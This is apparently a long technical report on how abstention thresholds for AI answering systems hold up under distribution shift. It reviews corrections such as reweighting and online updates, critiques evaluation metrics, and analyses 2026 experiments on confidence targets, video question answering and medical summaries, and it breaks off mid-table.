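When shift harms a selective classifier, Rabanser and Papernot recommend importance weighting or adapting the model to the new data. Weighting the validation set this way changes the threshold but not the ranking of answers. With the original help-desk score, the operator would only learn that no threshold meets the target.

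### Reweighting by class frequencies

For label shift, the weights depend on an example's class instead of its input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) handles both cases the same way, by weighting each example in proportion to how much more likely it is under the new distribution. Suppose out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the classes a system knows, rise from 6.25% of traffic to 30%. Each out-of-scope validation example gets a weight of 30/6.25 = 4.8, and every other example gets a weight of 70/93.75 ≈ 0.75.

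The operator already knows the classes of the validation examples, so the only new information needed is the class frequencies in deployment. Unlabelled data can supply these if inputs within each class look the same as before. Suppose that in validation the system flagged 80% of out-of-scope requests as out of scope, along with 5% of the others, and that it now flags 27.5% of all requests. If the new out-of-scope share is *π*, then

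0.80*π* + 0.05(1 − *π*) = 0.275,

which gives *π* = 0.30. But if the new out-of-scope requests are harder to recognise than the old ones, the 80% no longer applies and the estimate will be too low.

### Validating again on fresh labels

The most direct correction is to label a sample of deployment questions and repeat the validation. The operator doesn't need weights or a theory of what changed, so this method also handles conditional shift.

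Revalidating the threshold on new data requires as many labels as the original validation, which was 179 answered examples in the earlier calculation. If someone labels 50 questions a week and the system answers half of them, collecting that many would take more than seven weeks, and the questions may change again in that time.

The sample should include questions that the system declined, because labels for released answers can be used to evaluate the current threshold or a stricter one, but not a more lenient one.

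Repeated validation also brings back the problem of multiple tests. If an operator validates on a new sample every month with *δ* = 5%, the chance that at least one bad threshold passes within a year can reach 46%. Dividing *δ* by twelve limits this chance to 5%, but raises the minimum number of error-free answers needed each month from 29 to 53.

### A controlled comparison on CLINC150

Priye and colleagues compared several corrections on user requests from CLINC150. They used five trained models, with 30 random splits of the data for each. Their target precision, the share of released answers that are right, was 0.90, which is equivalent to a selective risk of 10%. They created label shift by adding out-of-scope requests, and conditional shift by making some confident right answers wrong.

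| Change in the data | Correction | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out-of-scope requests | None | 0.753 | – |
| 30% out-of-scope requests | Exact reweighting | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| 30% out-of-scope requests | Estimated reweighting | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| 5% conditional shift | Fresh labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| 10% conditional shift | Fresh labels | No threshold passed | 0 |

With 30% out-of-scope requests, the old threshold let through wrong answers about a quarter of the time. Exact reweighting used the true class frequencies and met the target, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests.

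Exact reweighting relied on rejection sampling, which keeps only 6.25/30 = 21% of the examples when out-of-scope requests rise from 6.25% to 30%. Weighting the examples instead would give an effective sample size of 51%, by a rule of thumb. A smaller sample requires a larger margin below the target error rate, which helps explain why precision ended up at 0.935 instead of closer to 0.90.

Reweighting missed the target when the ratios were estimated with a classifier trained to tell the old data from the new. This version had higher coverage than the exact method, but too many of the additional answers were wrong. Out of 1,000 requests, the exact method releases about 455 answers with 30 mistakes, and the estimated one about 687 with 91 mistakes. The 232 additional answers include about 61 mistakes, or more than a quarter. (These counts are approximate because the reported precision is averaged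 only over runs that released answers.) An estimate that understated the growth in out-of-scope requests would produce this pattern.

Reweighting cannot correct the conditional shift because the inputs are as frequent as before, so every weight equals 1. Fresh labels restored the target at a 5% shift but roughly halved coverage. At a 10% shift, no run in the experiment produced a passing threshold.

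With a 10% shift, more labels would probably not have helped, because the new errors were among the confident answers. If a tenth of the right answers at every high score become wrong, selective risk is at least 10% at every high threshold, and raising the threshold further doesn't remove the new errors. With a 5% shift, the new errors account for half of the allowed 10% risk, so the system has to withhold more of the answers that were already doubtful.

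An operator also has to notice the shift before ordering new labels. The experiment's monitor detected a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. It had few labels. If a probe is one request, labelling 5% of them gives about 100 labels, and a shift of that size adds at most two or three errors. The monitor also checked two signals at 40 points in time, with a Bonferroni correction to limit false alarms, so any one check required strong evidence to raise an alarm.

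### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels are slow and expensive to collect, so an operator might hope to estimate the new error rate from confidence scores alone. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proposes a method called ATC for estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled data. ATC uses labelled data to choose a cut-off so that the share of answers with scores at or above it equals the model's accuracy. On new data, it uses the share of answers at or above the same cut-off as its estimate of accuracy.

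In the ten-answer table at the start of this report, six answers are right and six score at least 0.74, so ATC sets the cut-off at 0.74. These are not all the same answers, since one of the six scoring at least 0.74 is wrong and one of the four scoring below it is right. If only 45% of new answers score at least 0.74, ATC estimates an accuracy of 45%.

ATC uses this cut-off to estimate overall accuracy, not to decide which answers to release. It counts every answer at or above 0.74 as right, although one in six of them is wrong, so the estimate is accurate only if equally many answers below the cut-off are right. To estimate selective risk, an operator would have to apply the method to released answers only.

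Garg and colleagues expect ATC's estimates to be useful if the cut-off transfers to the new data, meaning that there are still as many wrong answers above it as correct answers below it. Conditional shift can upset this balance without changing any score. In the earlier sales tax example, accuracy would fall while ATC's estimate stayed the same.

No method can avoid this problem without an assumption, because a pure conditional shift cannot be detected from unlabelled data. If the same questions, answers and scores are consistent with an accuracy of either 90% or 50%, any single estimate of accuracy is off by at least 20 percentage points in one of the two cases.

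Assumptions about the shift rule out some of these possibilities. Under covariate shift, for example, reweighting the labeled validation examples can recover accuracy on the new data if the validation set covered the relevant questions. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) instead relies on an assumption about the confidence scores. A sudden fall in its accuracy estimate is a good reason to collect labels, but a stable estimate does not validate a threshold.

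### Allowing for a worst-case shift

An operator with no deployment data can add a safety margin before launch. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe earlier work by Cauchois and colleagues that does this for prediction sets. The method assumes that the new distribution lies within a stated distance of the old one, measured by an *f*-divergence such as total variation distance. It then sets an error target on the old data that is strict enough to keep the error rate acceptable for every distribution within that distance.

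The earlier bound on selective risk, *r* + *ε*/*c*, gives a simple correction for selective answering. To guarantee a selective risk of at most *α* after a shift of size *ε*, the operator validates the threshold against the stricter target *α* − *ε*/*c*, where *c* is coverage on the old data. For *α* = 10% and *ε* = 0.02, the stricter target is 7.5% at 80% coverage and 6% at 50% coverage. At 20% coverage it is zero, so no amount of data could validate the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but also lowers coverage, which makes the target stricter.

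The margin also increases the number of labels needed. With *δ* = 5%, a threshold with no errors needs 49 answered examples to pass at a target of 6%, compared with 29 at 10%. The margin has these effects even if no shift happens. Gibbs and Candès point out that Cauchois and colleagues must fix one conservative value because they have no data to estimate the size of the shift. A system that receives labels during deployment can instead use them to adjust how conservative its threshold is.

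### Adjusting the threshold online

Gibbs and Candès studied a forecaster that issues a prediction set at each step and then learns the right answer. A tolerance *α*ₜ controls the size of the set, and a lower tolerance makes the set larger. After each step, the forecaster updates the tolerance by

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is a step size. With *α* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.005, a miss lowers the tolerance by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss cancels nine hits, so the tolerance stays level only if the forecaster misses 10% of the time.

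They proved that after *T* steps the share of misses differs from *α* by at most

(max{*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁} + *γ*)/(*Tγ*).

This holds for any sequence of data, however it shifts. If the tolerance falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer and can't miss, so the tolerance stops falling. A similar argument limits how far it can rise. Because the tolerance stays within a narrow range, hits and misses must nearly balance over a long period. *When World Models Lie* (2026), a paper on safety analysis with learned models of an environment, states that the result requires that the tolerance not be clipped to keep it within bounds.

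The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With *α*₁ = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.005, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 points after 10,000. A larger step size tightens the bound sooner, but the method may then swing between sets that are too small and too large.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on predicting stock volatility, with a target of 90%. They measured how often its prediction sets contained the true value within moving windows of 500 trading days. For four stocks, which they chose from twelve because a fixed tolerance clearly failed on them, this rate stayed within the range expected if errors were independent and occurred 10% of the time. One of the four was Fannie Mae, for which the fixed tolerance failed during the 2008 financial crisis.

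A long-run average miss rate of 10% still allows periods with many more misses. The 2021 paper also bounded how far the method is from its target at a typical step, but the bound required knowing the size of the shift, assuming a particular model of how the data change, and never refitting the forecasting model. A later paper by the same two statisticians, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), proved a similar result without these three assumptions.

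### Why the online target is not selective risk

A selective system can use a similar rule for its threshold:

*τ*ₜ₊₁ = *τ*ₜ + *γ*(errₜ − *α*).

Here errₜ is 1 if the system released a wrong answer and 0 if it released a right one or abstained. A mistake raises the threshold, and anything else lowers it slightly. Adding up the changes over *T* questions gives

(number of mistakes)/*T* = *α* + (*τ*ₜ₊₁ − *τ*₁)/(*γT*), with the final threshold taken at *t* = *T*.

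As long as the threshold stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks towards zero and the left side approaches *α*. The left side is the answered-and-wrong rate, because it divides by all questions, including those the system declined. Selective risk equals this rate divided by coverage, so it approaches *α*/coverage. With *α* = 10%, selective risk approaches 20% at half coverage and 50% at one-fifth coverage.

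This happens because the rule counts an abstention as a success. Suppose *γ* = 0.01 and the system answers 500 of 1,000 questions, getting 100 wrong. The mistakes raise the threshold by 100 × 0.009 = 0.9, and the 400 correct answers and 500 abstentions lower it by 900 × 0.001 = 0.9. The threshold has no net change, even though a fifth of the released answers are wrong. Kotte derives the same relation for language models.

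Updating the threshold only after released answers measures errors as a share of those answers, so the updates balance at a selective risk of *α*. But the threshold can then get stuck. Suppose it starts at 0.75, scores never exceed 1, and a shift makes every answer wrong. After 28 mistakes, the threshold passes 1 and the system stops answering. With no released answers, the threshold stops updating, so the system keeps declining questions even if its answers would be reliable again, unless someone labels questions that it declined.

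### The report on 16 dataset transfers

Kotte tested fixed and online thresholds on language models moved from one dataset to another. For finding names, the models moved from news text to social media posts or Wikipedia. For answering questions, they moved from trivia to questions people typed into Google. The tests covered 16 combinations of model and transfer, with a target risk of 10%. Risk exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 with the fixed threshold, and also in 14 with the online rule at each of the seven step sizes tested.

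The online result is unreliable because the printed update has the wrong sign. It reads

*λ*ₜ = *λ*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*(*α* − effₜ),

where effₜ is the loss if the system answered and 0 if it abstained. The system answers when its score is at least *λ*, so a mistake lowers the threshold and makes further answers more likely. The explanation below the equation gives the same direction. The appendix repeats the equation in its pseudocode and again in a theorem, where it is called "the implemented update".

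The experiment appears to have run this reversed rule. On social media posts, the smallest model abstained on 1% of inputs and had a risk of 53% on the rest. With the correct sign and the reported step size of 0.01, that many errors would have raised the threshold by about 0.004 per input, enough to cross the whole range of scores within about 240 of the dataset's 1,287 inputs. The model could have kept answering nearly everything only if almost all its scores were tied at the maximum. Average abstention also fell from 59% to 26% as the step size increased, as expected if errors were lowering the threshold.

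The sign error also undermines the theory. Adding up the printed updates still gives an average loss near *α* if the threshold never reaches the end of its range. But the reversed rule pushes the threshold away from the balance point, so the threshold tends to end up where the system answers almost everything or almost nothing. The appendix does not establish which rule the code used, so neither the 14 failures nor the success Kotte reports under gradual drift is evidence about online adjustment.

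At a 10% target, none of the 81 configurations for finding names and none of the 40 for answering questions passed validation on their original data. The fixed thresholds in the transfers therefore appear never to have been validated, so their result does not show that validated thresholds fail. The new data were also difficult. If the models had answered everything, their average loss would have been between 40% and 84%, so meeting the target would have required abstaining on at least a third of inputs in the easiest case and about four-fifths in the hardest.

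Kotte also tested a monitor that receives a label for every question, including those the system declines. It releases answers only at thresholds where an upper bound on the past error rate is below the target. It had no violations on the 16 transfers because it answered nothing. On an easier task, in which a 14-billion-parameter model extracted structured data from documents, it released 65% of the outputs without an error.

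Kotte argues that the online rule failed because it receives labels only for released answers, and proves that no procedure with such limited feedback can guarantee its target at all times under arbitrary shift. In the proof, the first released answer is wrong, so the error rate is 100%. But the same argument applies to a system that receives every label, because it also must answer before receiving the label.

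The monitor's own guarantee covers the average risk over all past questions that scored above the threshold, whether or not the system answered them. Suppose the system would have answered the first 10,000 such questions correctly, but it gets every later one wrong. After 500 mistakes, the average error rate is 4.8%. With 200 thresholds and *δ* = 10%, the monitor's allowance for sampling error adds about two percentage points, so the bound is still below 10% and the system keeps answering.

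## How evaluations measure a threshold under distribution shift

Operators need to know how their threshold performs on the new data, whether they keep the old one or correct it. Many evaluations don't measure this, because the evaluator either averages over all thresholds or uses the test labels to pick one. A system can do well in such an evaluation even though its actual threshold, fixed beforehand, misses the target.

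### Measures of ranking

The *area under the risk–coverage curve* is selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. For the ten-answer table, it is 27.2%. Even a perfect ranking would have an area of 11.3%, because four of the ten answers are wrong. The other 15.9 points, called the *excess area*, come from imperfect ranking. Researchers use the excess area because, as Rabanser and Papernot explain, the plain area favours models that are accurate when they answer everything.

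A newer variant multiplies accuracy by coverage at each point, which gives less weight to the few most confident answers. Multiplying selective risk by coverage gives the answered-and-wrong rate, which is the share of all questions answered incorrectly. The point where the confident mistake first appears in the table then counts as 10% instead of 50%.

*AUROC*, another common measure, is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs, and the right answer scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

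Measures such as AUROC include thresholds that no operator would use, so they can favour a confidence score that performs worse at the operator's target accuracy. On unambiguous questions from the Natural Questions dataset, Cole and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.843 for likelihood and 0.814 for sample diversity. Yet at 80% accuracy, the system could answer slightly more questions with diversity (44.8%) than with likelihood (44.2%).

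A confidence score can also have a high AUROC even when many answers tie at its most confident value. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, scored answers by semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.844, but many answers had zero entropy, the most confident score possible, and some of those were wrong.

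*Coverage at fixed accuracy* is the largest share of questions that the system can answer, taking the most confident first, while keeping accuracy at or above a chosen level. This is closer to what an operator wants to know. In the ten-answer table, coverage at 80% accuracy is 60%. But the evaluator needs the test labels to find this figure, so it relies on a hindsight threshold, and an operator does not have those labels. Choosing the best threshold on the test labels also favors thresholds that did well by chance, even when the data have not changed.

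At strict accuracy levels, coverage can depend on very few answers. In the table, coverage at 90% accuracy is 10%, or one answer. If the top two answers swapped places, coverage would be zero.

### When every score rises by 0.1

Suppose an operator with a target risk of 10% validates a threshold of 0.80 on 1,000 labelled questions. In deployment, the kinds of question and the quality of the answers stay the same, but a change in how the system computes confidence adds 0.1 to every score. (Scores need not be probabilities, so they can exceed 1.) The table shows 1,000 invented questions, with the same results before and after the change.

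| Score in validation | Score in deployment | Questions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 400 | 8 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 200 | 100 |

In validation, the system answers the 600 questions in the top two rows and gets 28 wrong. In deployment, the third row reaches the frozen threshold too, so the system answers 800 questions and gets 88 wrong. The usual measures barely register the change:

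| Measure | Validation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Coverage at 90% accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Calibration error | 7.2 points | 6.8 points |
| Coverage at the frozen threshold | 60% | 80% |
| Selective risk at the frozen threshold | 4.7% | 11.0% |

AUROC, coverage at 90% accuracy and the whole risk–coverage curve depend only on the order of the scores, so they stay the same. An evaluator who reported only these measures would miss that the system now exceeds its target risk.

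A worse curve also does not show how a frozen threshold would perform. Rabanser and Papernot corrupted test images with increasing severity and found that the curve fell further below the best possible one. But each point on a curve has its own threshold, so this result does not show how many mistakes a threshold chosen on clean images would have let through. If the corruption also lowered the confidence scores, that threshold might have withheld most of the mistakes.

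### Calibration error and missed targets

In this example, the added 0.1 reduces calibration error, the average gap between scores and actual accuracy. The highest scores were too low in validation, and the increase reduces their error by more than it raises the error of the other scores.

This measure treats scores that are too low the same as scores that are too high, and includes answers the system never releases. A threshold can also work well with badly calibrated scores, as an earlier example showed.

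A more direct approach is to compare the target risk with the risk that the threshold delivers. Phillips and colleagues do this with *target calibration error*. For each target *α*, they choose the most lenient threshold whose observed error rate on a calibration set is at most *α*, and then measure selective risk on separate test data. The result is the average of

|*R*(*α*) − *α*|

over a range of targets, where *R*(*α*) is the risk on the test data. In their experiments, the targets ran from 5% to 30%.

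The measure uses thresholds chosen in advance, but it penalises risk below the target as much as risk above it. With a 10% target, a realised risk of 5% counts the same as one of 15%, although only 15% exceeds the target. Averaging over targets can also hide a failure at the target the operator needs.

Measuring risk is also a problem when a threshold releases no answers. Phillips and colleagues then use the error rate at full coverage as the realised risk. If that rate is 30%, a system that never answers and one that always answers both have an average gap of 12.5 percentage points between realised and target risk, over targets from 5% to 30%. They warn readers to keep this rule in mind when interpreting results at very strict targets.

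Some of their thresholds missed the target error rate badly even without a deliberate shift. For the model Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, entropy-based thresholds tuned to strict targets had error rates well above those targets on the test data. An evaluator who tested only on shifted data could wrongly blame the shift for such a miss.

### A 2020 test with mixed datasets

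In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) say they were the first to study selective prediction under domain shift in language processing. They trained BERT, an early Google language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. They also used five other datasets in the same format, with material such as news articles, trivia and web search results. BERT answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18–48% of the questions in each of the other datasets.

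Each experiment used two of the five datasets. One supplied 2,000 labelled examples that the developer could learn from. The other appeared only in the test, which combined 4,000 of its questions with 4,000 from SQuAD. The results below are averages over all 20 ordered pairs of datasets.

Kamath and colleagues compared BERT's raw probability for its answer with a separate predictor of correctness. The predictor used the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer.

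| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Correctness predictor, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Correctness predictor, trained on SQuAD and one other dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect order | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training the predictor partly on questions from one unfamiliar dataset helped even though it was tested on another. It helped most when the two datasets were similar, for instance when both took their passages from web pages. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

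The mixed test revealed a problem that would not have appeared in separate tests. Answers with a raw probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but 45% of the time on the other datasets, so in a mixture, overconfident wrong answers to unfamiliar questions rank above right answers to SQuAD questions. The predictor had almost no advantage over raw probabilities when the test contained only SQuAD questions or only unfamiliar ones.

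Overall calibration error could easily miss this problem. If SQuAD and unfamiliar questions were equally common among answers scoring 0.6, 62.5% of those answers would be right, so the score would look almost perfectly calibrated.

All the coverage figures in the table rely on hindsight thresholds, which require labels from the test mixture. An operator with only SQuAD labels could have chosen a very different threshold. BERT answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly without abstaining, so the lowest threshold with an observed accuracy of 80% would have released every answer. On the test mixtures, releasing every answer gives an average accuracy of only about 60%.

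Although overall accuracy was 80%, it also differed greatly between SQuAD questions and the others. With raw probabilities, about 92% of the released answers to SQuAD questions were right, compared with 58% of those to the other questions. With the better predictor, the figures were 89% and 60%.

On the reported averages, nearly all the extra coverage came from SQuAD questions. Out of 8,000 test questions, the system answered about 2,380 SQuAD questions and 1,480 others using raw probabilities, and about 3,030 and 1,450 using the predictor. People asking unfamiliar questions would therefore have received about as many answers as before, and four in ten of those answers would still have been wrong.

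### Testing a frozen threshold

To test a frozen threshold, the evaluator has to choose it as an operator would, without labels from the shifted data, and then leave it alone. A full test would work as follows:

1. Fix the target risk *α*, the failure probability *δ*, the grading rule, the groups and the shifts before looking at any results.
2. Use one set of labelled data to fit the confidence score, a second to choose the threshold and a third for testing.
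3. Apply the threshold unchanged to unshifted test data, and then to data with each kind of shift.
4. Report the realised selective risk and coverage, with an interval for each, overall and for each group.
5. Repeat the choice of threshold on many validation draws, and report the share of draws whose threshold misses the target.
6. Report separately how often the procedure finds no threshold or the system answers nothing.

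The separation in step 2 has to cover every adjustment to the score. Phillips and colleagues combined semantic entropy with a trained predictor of correctness, but they fitted the combination on the same examples as the predictor. They acknowledge that this introduces a mild optimistic bias.

The unshifted test in step 3 is a control. If the threshold misses its target there too, the cause may be the validation procedure or chance. A confidence interval helps show whether chance could explain the miss. Suppose the system gets 30 of 250 released answers wrong. The observed risk is 12%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 17%, so the system may still meet a 10% target. If many questions concern the same document, the evaluator should calculate the interval by resampling whole documents.

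Evaluations can test the guarantee by repeatedly drawing calibration data, setting a threshold on each draw, and counting how many thresholds miss the target. With *δ* = 5%, no more than about 50 of 1,000 draws should miss it on unshifted data. The test set must be large, because good thresholds can appear to miss the target on a small one.

Under distribution shift, the share of thresholds that miss the target mainly shows whether the shift raises risk by more than the margin between the original risk and the target. Thresholds from different draws are often similar, so a large shift can make nearly all of them miss, and a small one may make almost none miss.

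Draws that produce no threshold never count as misses, so the evaluator should also report misses as a share of the thresholds produced. A system can also avoid every violation by never answering, as Kotte's monitor did on the 16 dataset transfers.

Results by group would reveal a gap like the one between 92% and 58% in Kamath and colleagues' experiment. Each type of shift also needs its own results, because a threshold may still work with a new mix of topics but fail after a change to the prompt. The evaluator has to check the grading for each dataset too, because strict grading can exaggerate the effect of a shift. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident answers that had been marked wrong in one pairing, with TriviaQA as the unfamiliar dataset. In 62 of them, the model had given a valid alternative answer or selected slightly different text from the reference answer.

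Hindsight thresholds are still useful for diagnosis. In the example where every score rises by 0.1, the frozen threshold misses its target, but coverage at 90% accuracy remains 60%, so moving the threshold would solve the problem. If even a hindsight threshold cannot reach the target at a useful coverage, the operator needs a better score or a better model.

### Announced confidence targets

Some evaluations state the threshold in the prompt, and the model then answers or abstains. Kalai and colleagues argue that if benchmarks state the confidence target and its penalty for wrong answers, one model could be best at every target by answering whenever its chance of being right is above the target. They call this *behavioural calibration* and propose auditing it by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets. If the instructions leave out the penalty, a model that abstains more often does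 better under some penalties and worse under others.

The result of such a test depends on how well the model judges its answers and on whether it follows the instruction, because the operator does not apply a threshold to a score.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that announced penalties for wrong answers had little effect on whether models answered. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% confident. The ten models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, still answered almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

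Wang and colleagues then applied the cost rule to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, this improved every model's average score for penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's normalised score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten scores stayed below zero, so the models would have done better by never answering. Their stated confidence was far from their accuracy, with calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85, so the rule still let through too many wrong answers.

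In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) stated a threshold instead of a penalty, telling four models to answer multiple-choice questions only when their confidence exceeded a given percentage, which varied from 0 to 100. They report that abstention depended strongly on both the threshold and the model's own confidence. A threshold may be easier for models to follow than a penalty, which they must first convert into a threshold, but the two studies also used different models and questions.

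The wording of the prompt mattered too. The instruction that Kumaran and colleagues used for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. They tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%, so their Gemma result applies to a prompt selected for its effect on abstention.

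A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still make many mistakes. In another phase of the study, GPT-4o was allowed to abstain but was not given a threshold. Its confidence predicted its abstentions much better than question difficulty did. It declined 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

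Telling models the scoring rule had a limited effect in Zong, Li and colleagues' *I-CALM* (2026). The prompt gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering has the higher expected score when *p* − (1 − *p*) > 0.4, or *p* > 0.7. A model that estimated *p* correctly and followed this rule would get fewer than 30% of its answers wrong on average. On PopQA, a set of factual questions with many obscure subjects, the error rates among answered questions were 32% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 36% for GPT-5 mini and 52% for Llama-3-8B. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have raised the cut-off to 99.4%, but the error rate stayed at about 42%.

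Zong and colleagues also asked for a best guess after each abstention, to check whether the model was withholding right or wrong answers. With the payoffs, GPT-5 mini abstained on 64% of the questions it ultimately got wrong and answered 81% of those it got right. By contrast, when they simply told Llama to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 0.2% of the questions and withheld more than 99% of its right answers. Evaluators can run the same check on a frozen threshold, where the withheld answers are already available.

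An operator who wants a guarantee can treat the number in the prompt as a setting to validate. For example, they could run the labelled questions with announced targets of 95%, 90% and 80%, then apply fixed-sequence testing to the results in that order. This works even if the model does not follow the number exactly, because the test uses the measured error rate at each setting.

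## Experiments that carried a fixed threshold to new data

In four experiments from 2026, researchers chose a threshold on one kind of data, applied it unchanged to another, and measured the errors. Selective risk barely changed in one experiment, while in another more than a quarter of the released answers were wrong. A threshold can still meet its risk target on new data either because the error rate at each score stayed the same or because the original risk was so far below the target that even a large increase did not exceed it. An operator who expects the data to change further needs to know which of these happened, because in the second case another increase could push the risk above the target.

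### Videos with two-thirds of the frames removed

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The questions were split equally among why or how something happened, the order of events, and descriptions that a single frame can usually supply. The model saw up to 18 frames of each video, chose one of five answers and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. The system released every answer whose confidence reached the threshold. Ortiz then asked the model the same questions with only six frames per video.

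At a threshold of 0.71, selective risk was 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with six. Coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| | 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 226 | 212 |
| Right answers released | 173 | 146 |
| Wrong answers | 70 | 80 |
| Wrong answers released | 18 | 15 |

(The other four and eight questions had no usable answer.)

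Ortiz nevertheless counts this as a failure of the model's confidence scores, because they should have fallen much more when the model lost two-thirds of its visual evidence. The median stayed at 0.9, and the mean fell only from 0.832 to 0.804.

This reading is flawed because a confidence score should follow the chance of being right, which barely changed. Without abstention, the error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%. Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points and mean confidence by 2.8, so the gap between them grew only from 6.8 points to 7.8. If confidence had fallen by two-thirds, as the number of frames did, its mean would have been about 0.28 for answers that were right 73% of the time, and the threshold would have withheld most of the right answers. Ortiz acknowledges that videos are repetitive and that many questions can still be answered from a few frames, which is a reason not to expect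 confidence to fall in proportion to the number of frames.

One of the paper's illustrations has the same problem. When the model was shown 18 frames and asked how a brown dog keeps a white dog down, it answered correctly with a confidence of 1.00. When it was shown six frames, it answered wrongly with a confidence of 0.70. Ortiz presents the wrong answer as overconfidence, but the system would have withheld it because 0.70 is below the threshold of 0.71.

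Ortiz proposes that confidence should never be more than slightly above the accuracy that the best possible predictor could achieve from the same evidence. Ortiz says that the experiment does not estimate that accuracy. The best predictor must be at least as accurate as Gemini, which was right 73% of the time with six frames, and it might be right more than 80% of the time. A mean confidence of 0.804 may therefore be within the proposed limit.

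A separate run that used the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters supports Ortiz better. When all six frames came from the first half of the video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the mean probability of the chosen letter fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The gap between the two nearly doubled, from 4.7 points to 8.8, so this score did not reflect some of the lost accuracy. The threshold on stated confidence still worked fairly well when the frames came from only one half of each video, with a selective risk of 8.9% for the first half and 10.3% for the second.

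The frozen threshold of 0.71 worked because high-confidence answers were about as reliable with six frames as with 18. Of the 191 answers released with 18 frames, 189 had a confidence of at least 0.9, so the threshold was in effect 0.9. Answers at or above that level were wrong 9.0% of the time with 18 frames and 8.8% of the time with six. The share of answers that reached it fell from 64% to 55%. Users therefore got fewer answers, but a threshold is supposed to release fewer when the questions get harder, so the lower coverage does not mean the threshold failed.

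The stable average does conceal opposite movements in the three types of question:

| Type of question | Wrong/released, 18 frames | Wrong/released, 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 3/57 | 1/40 |
| Order of events | 9/53 | 3/40 |
| Descriptions | 6/81 | 11/81 |

For descriptions, selective risk rose from 7.4% to 13.6% with no fall in coverage. That rise is five extra mistakes, which could be chance. If it isn't, an operator whose users mostly ask for descriptions would have missed a 10% target, and the average stayed down only because of the other two types of question.

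The samples are also too small to validate a 10% target. Ortiz picked the threshold by trying 25 values on the same 300 questions, without a statistical test. With 18 errors in 191 answers, the exact 95% upper bound on selective risk is about 14%, even before correcting for the 25 values tried. With six frames, 15 errors in 161 answers are compatible with a risk of roughly 6% to 15%. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large failure, but it could easily have missed an increase in risk of a few percentage points.

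### Medical summaries and the spare margin

In the video experiment, the original risk was less than one percentage point below 10%, so a margin cannot explain the result. A test on medical summaries shows the opposite case. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for important sentences in a patient's record that are missing from a summary, and marks them for a clinician to review. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the summaries. GPT-5-mini scored every sentence of the record for importance and for how likely the summary was to have missed it. The system marked sentences that reached a threshold on both scores.

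This differs from selective answering because the system marks sentences and never withholds an answer. Its risk is the share of a document's important omissions that it fails to mark, averaged over documents. If a summary has four such omissions and the system marks three, the loss is 25%. A document with none has a loss of zero. The threshold does not change the number of omissions, so low coverage cannot magnify this risk as it magnifies selective risk.

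Bedi and colleagues set a target of 15% and validated the pair of thresholds by fixed-sequence testing with *δ* = 0.05, starting with the pairs that mark the most sentences. They did this separately for five kinds of document and applied each pair of thresholds, unchanged, to the other four. The table gives the average risk in per cent over 100 random splits of the data, with a row for each kind of document used to set the thresholds and a column for each kind used to test them.

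| | Dialogues | Hospital stays | X-ray reports | Discharge notes | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
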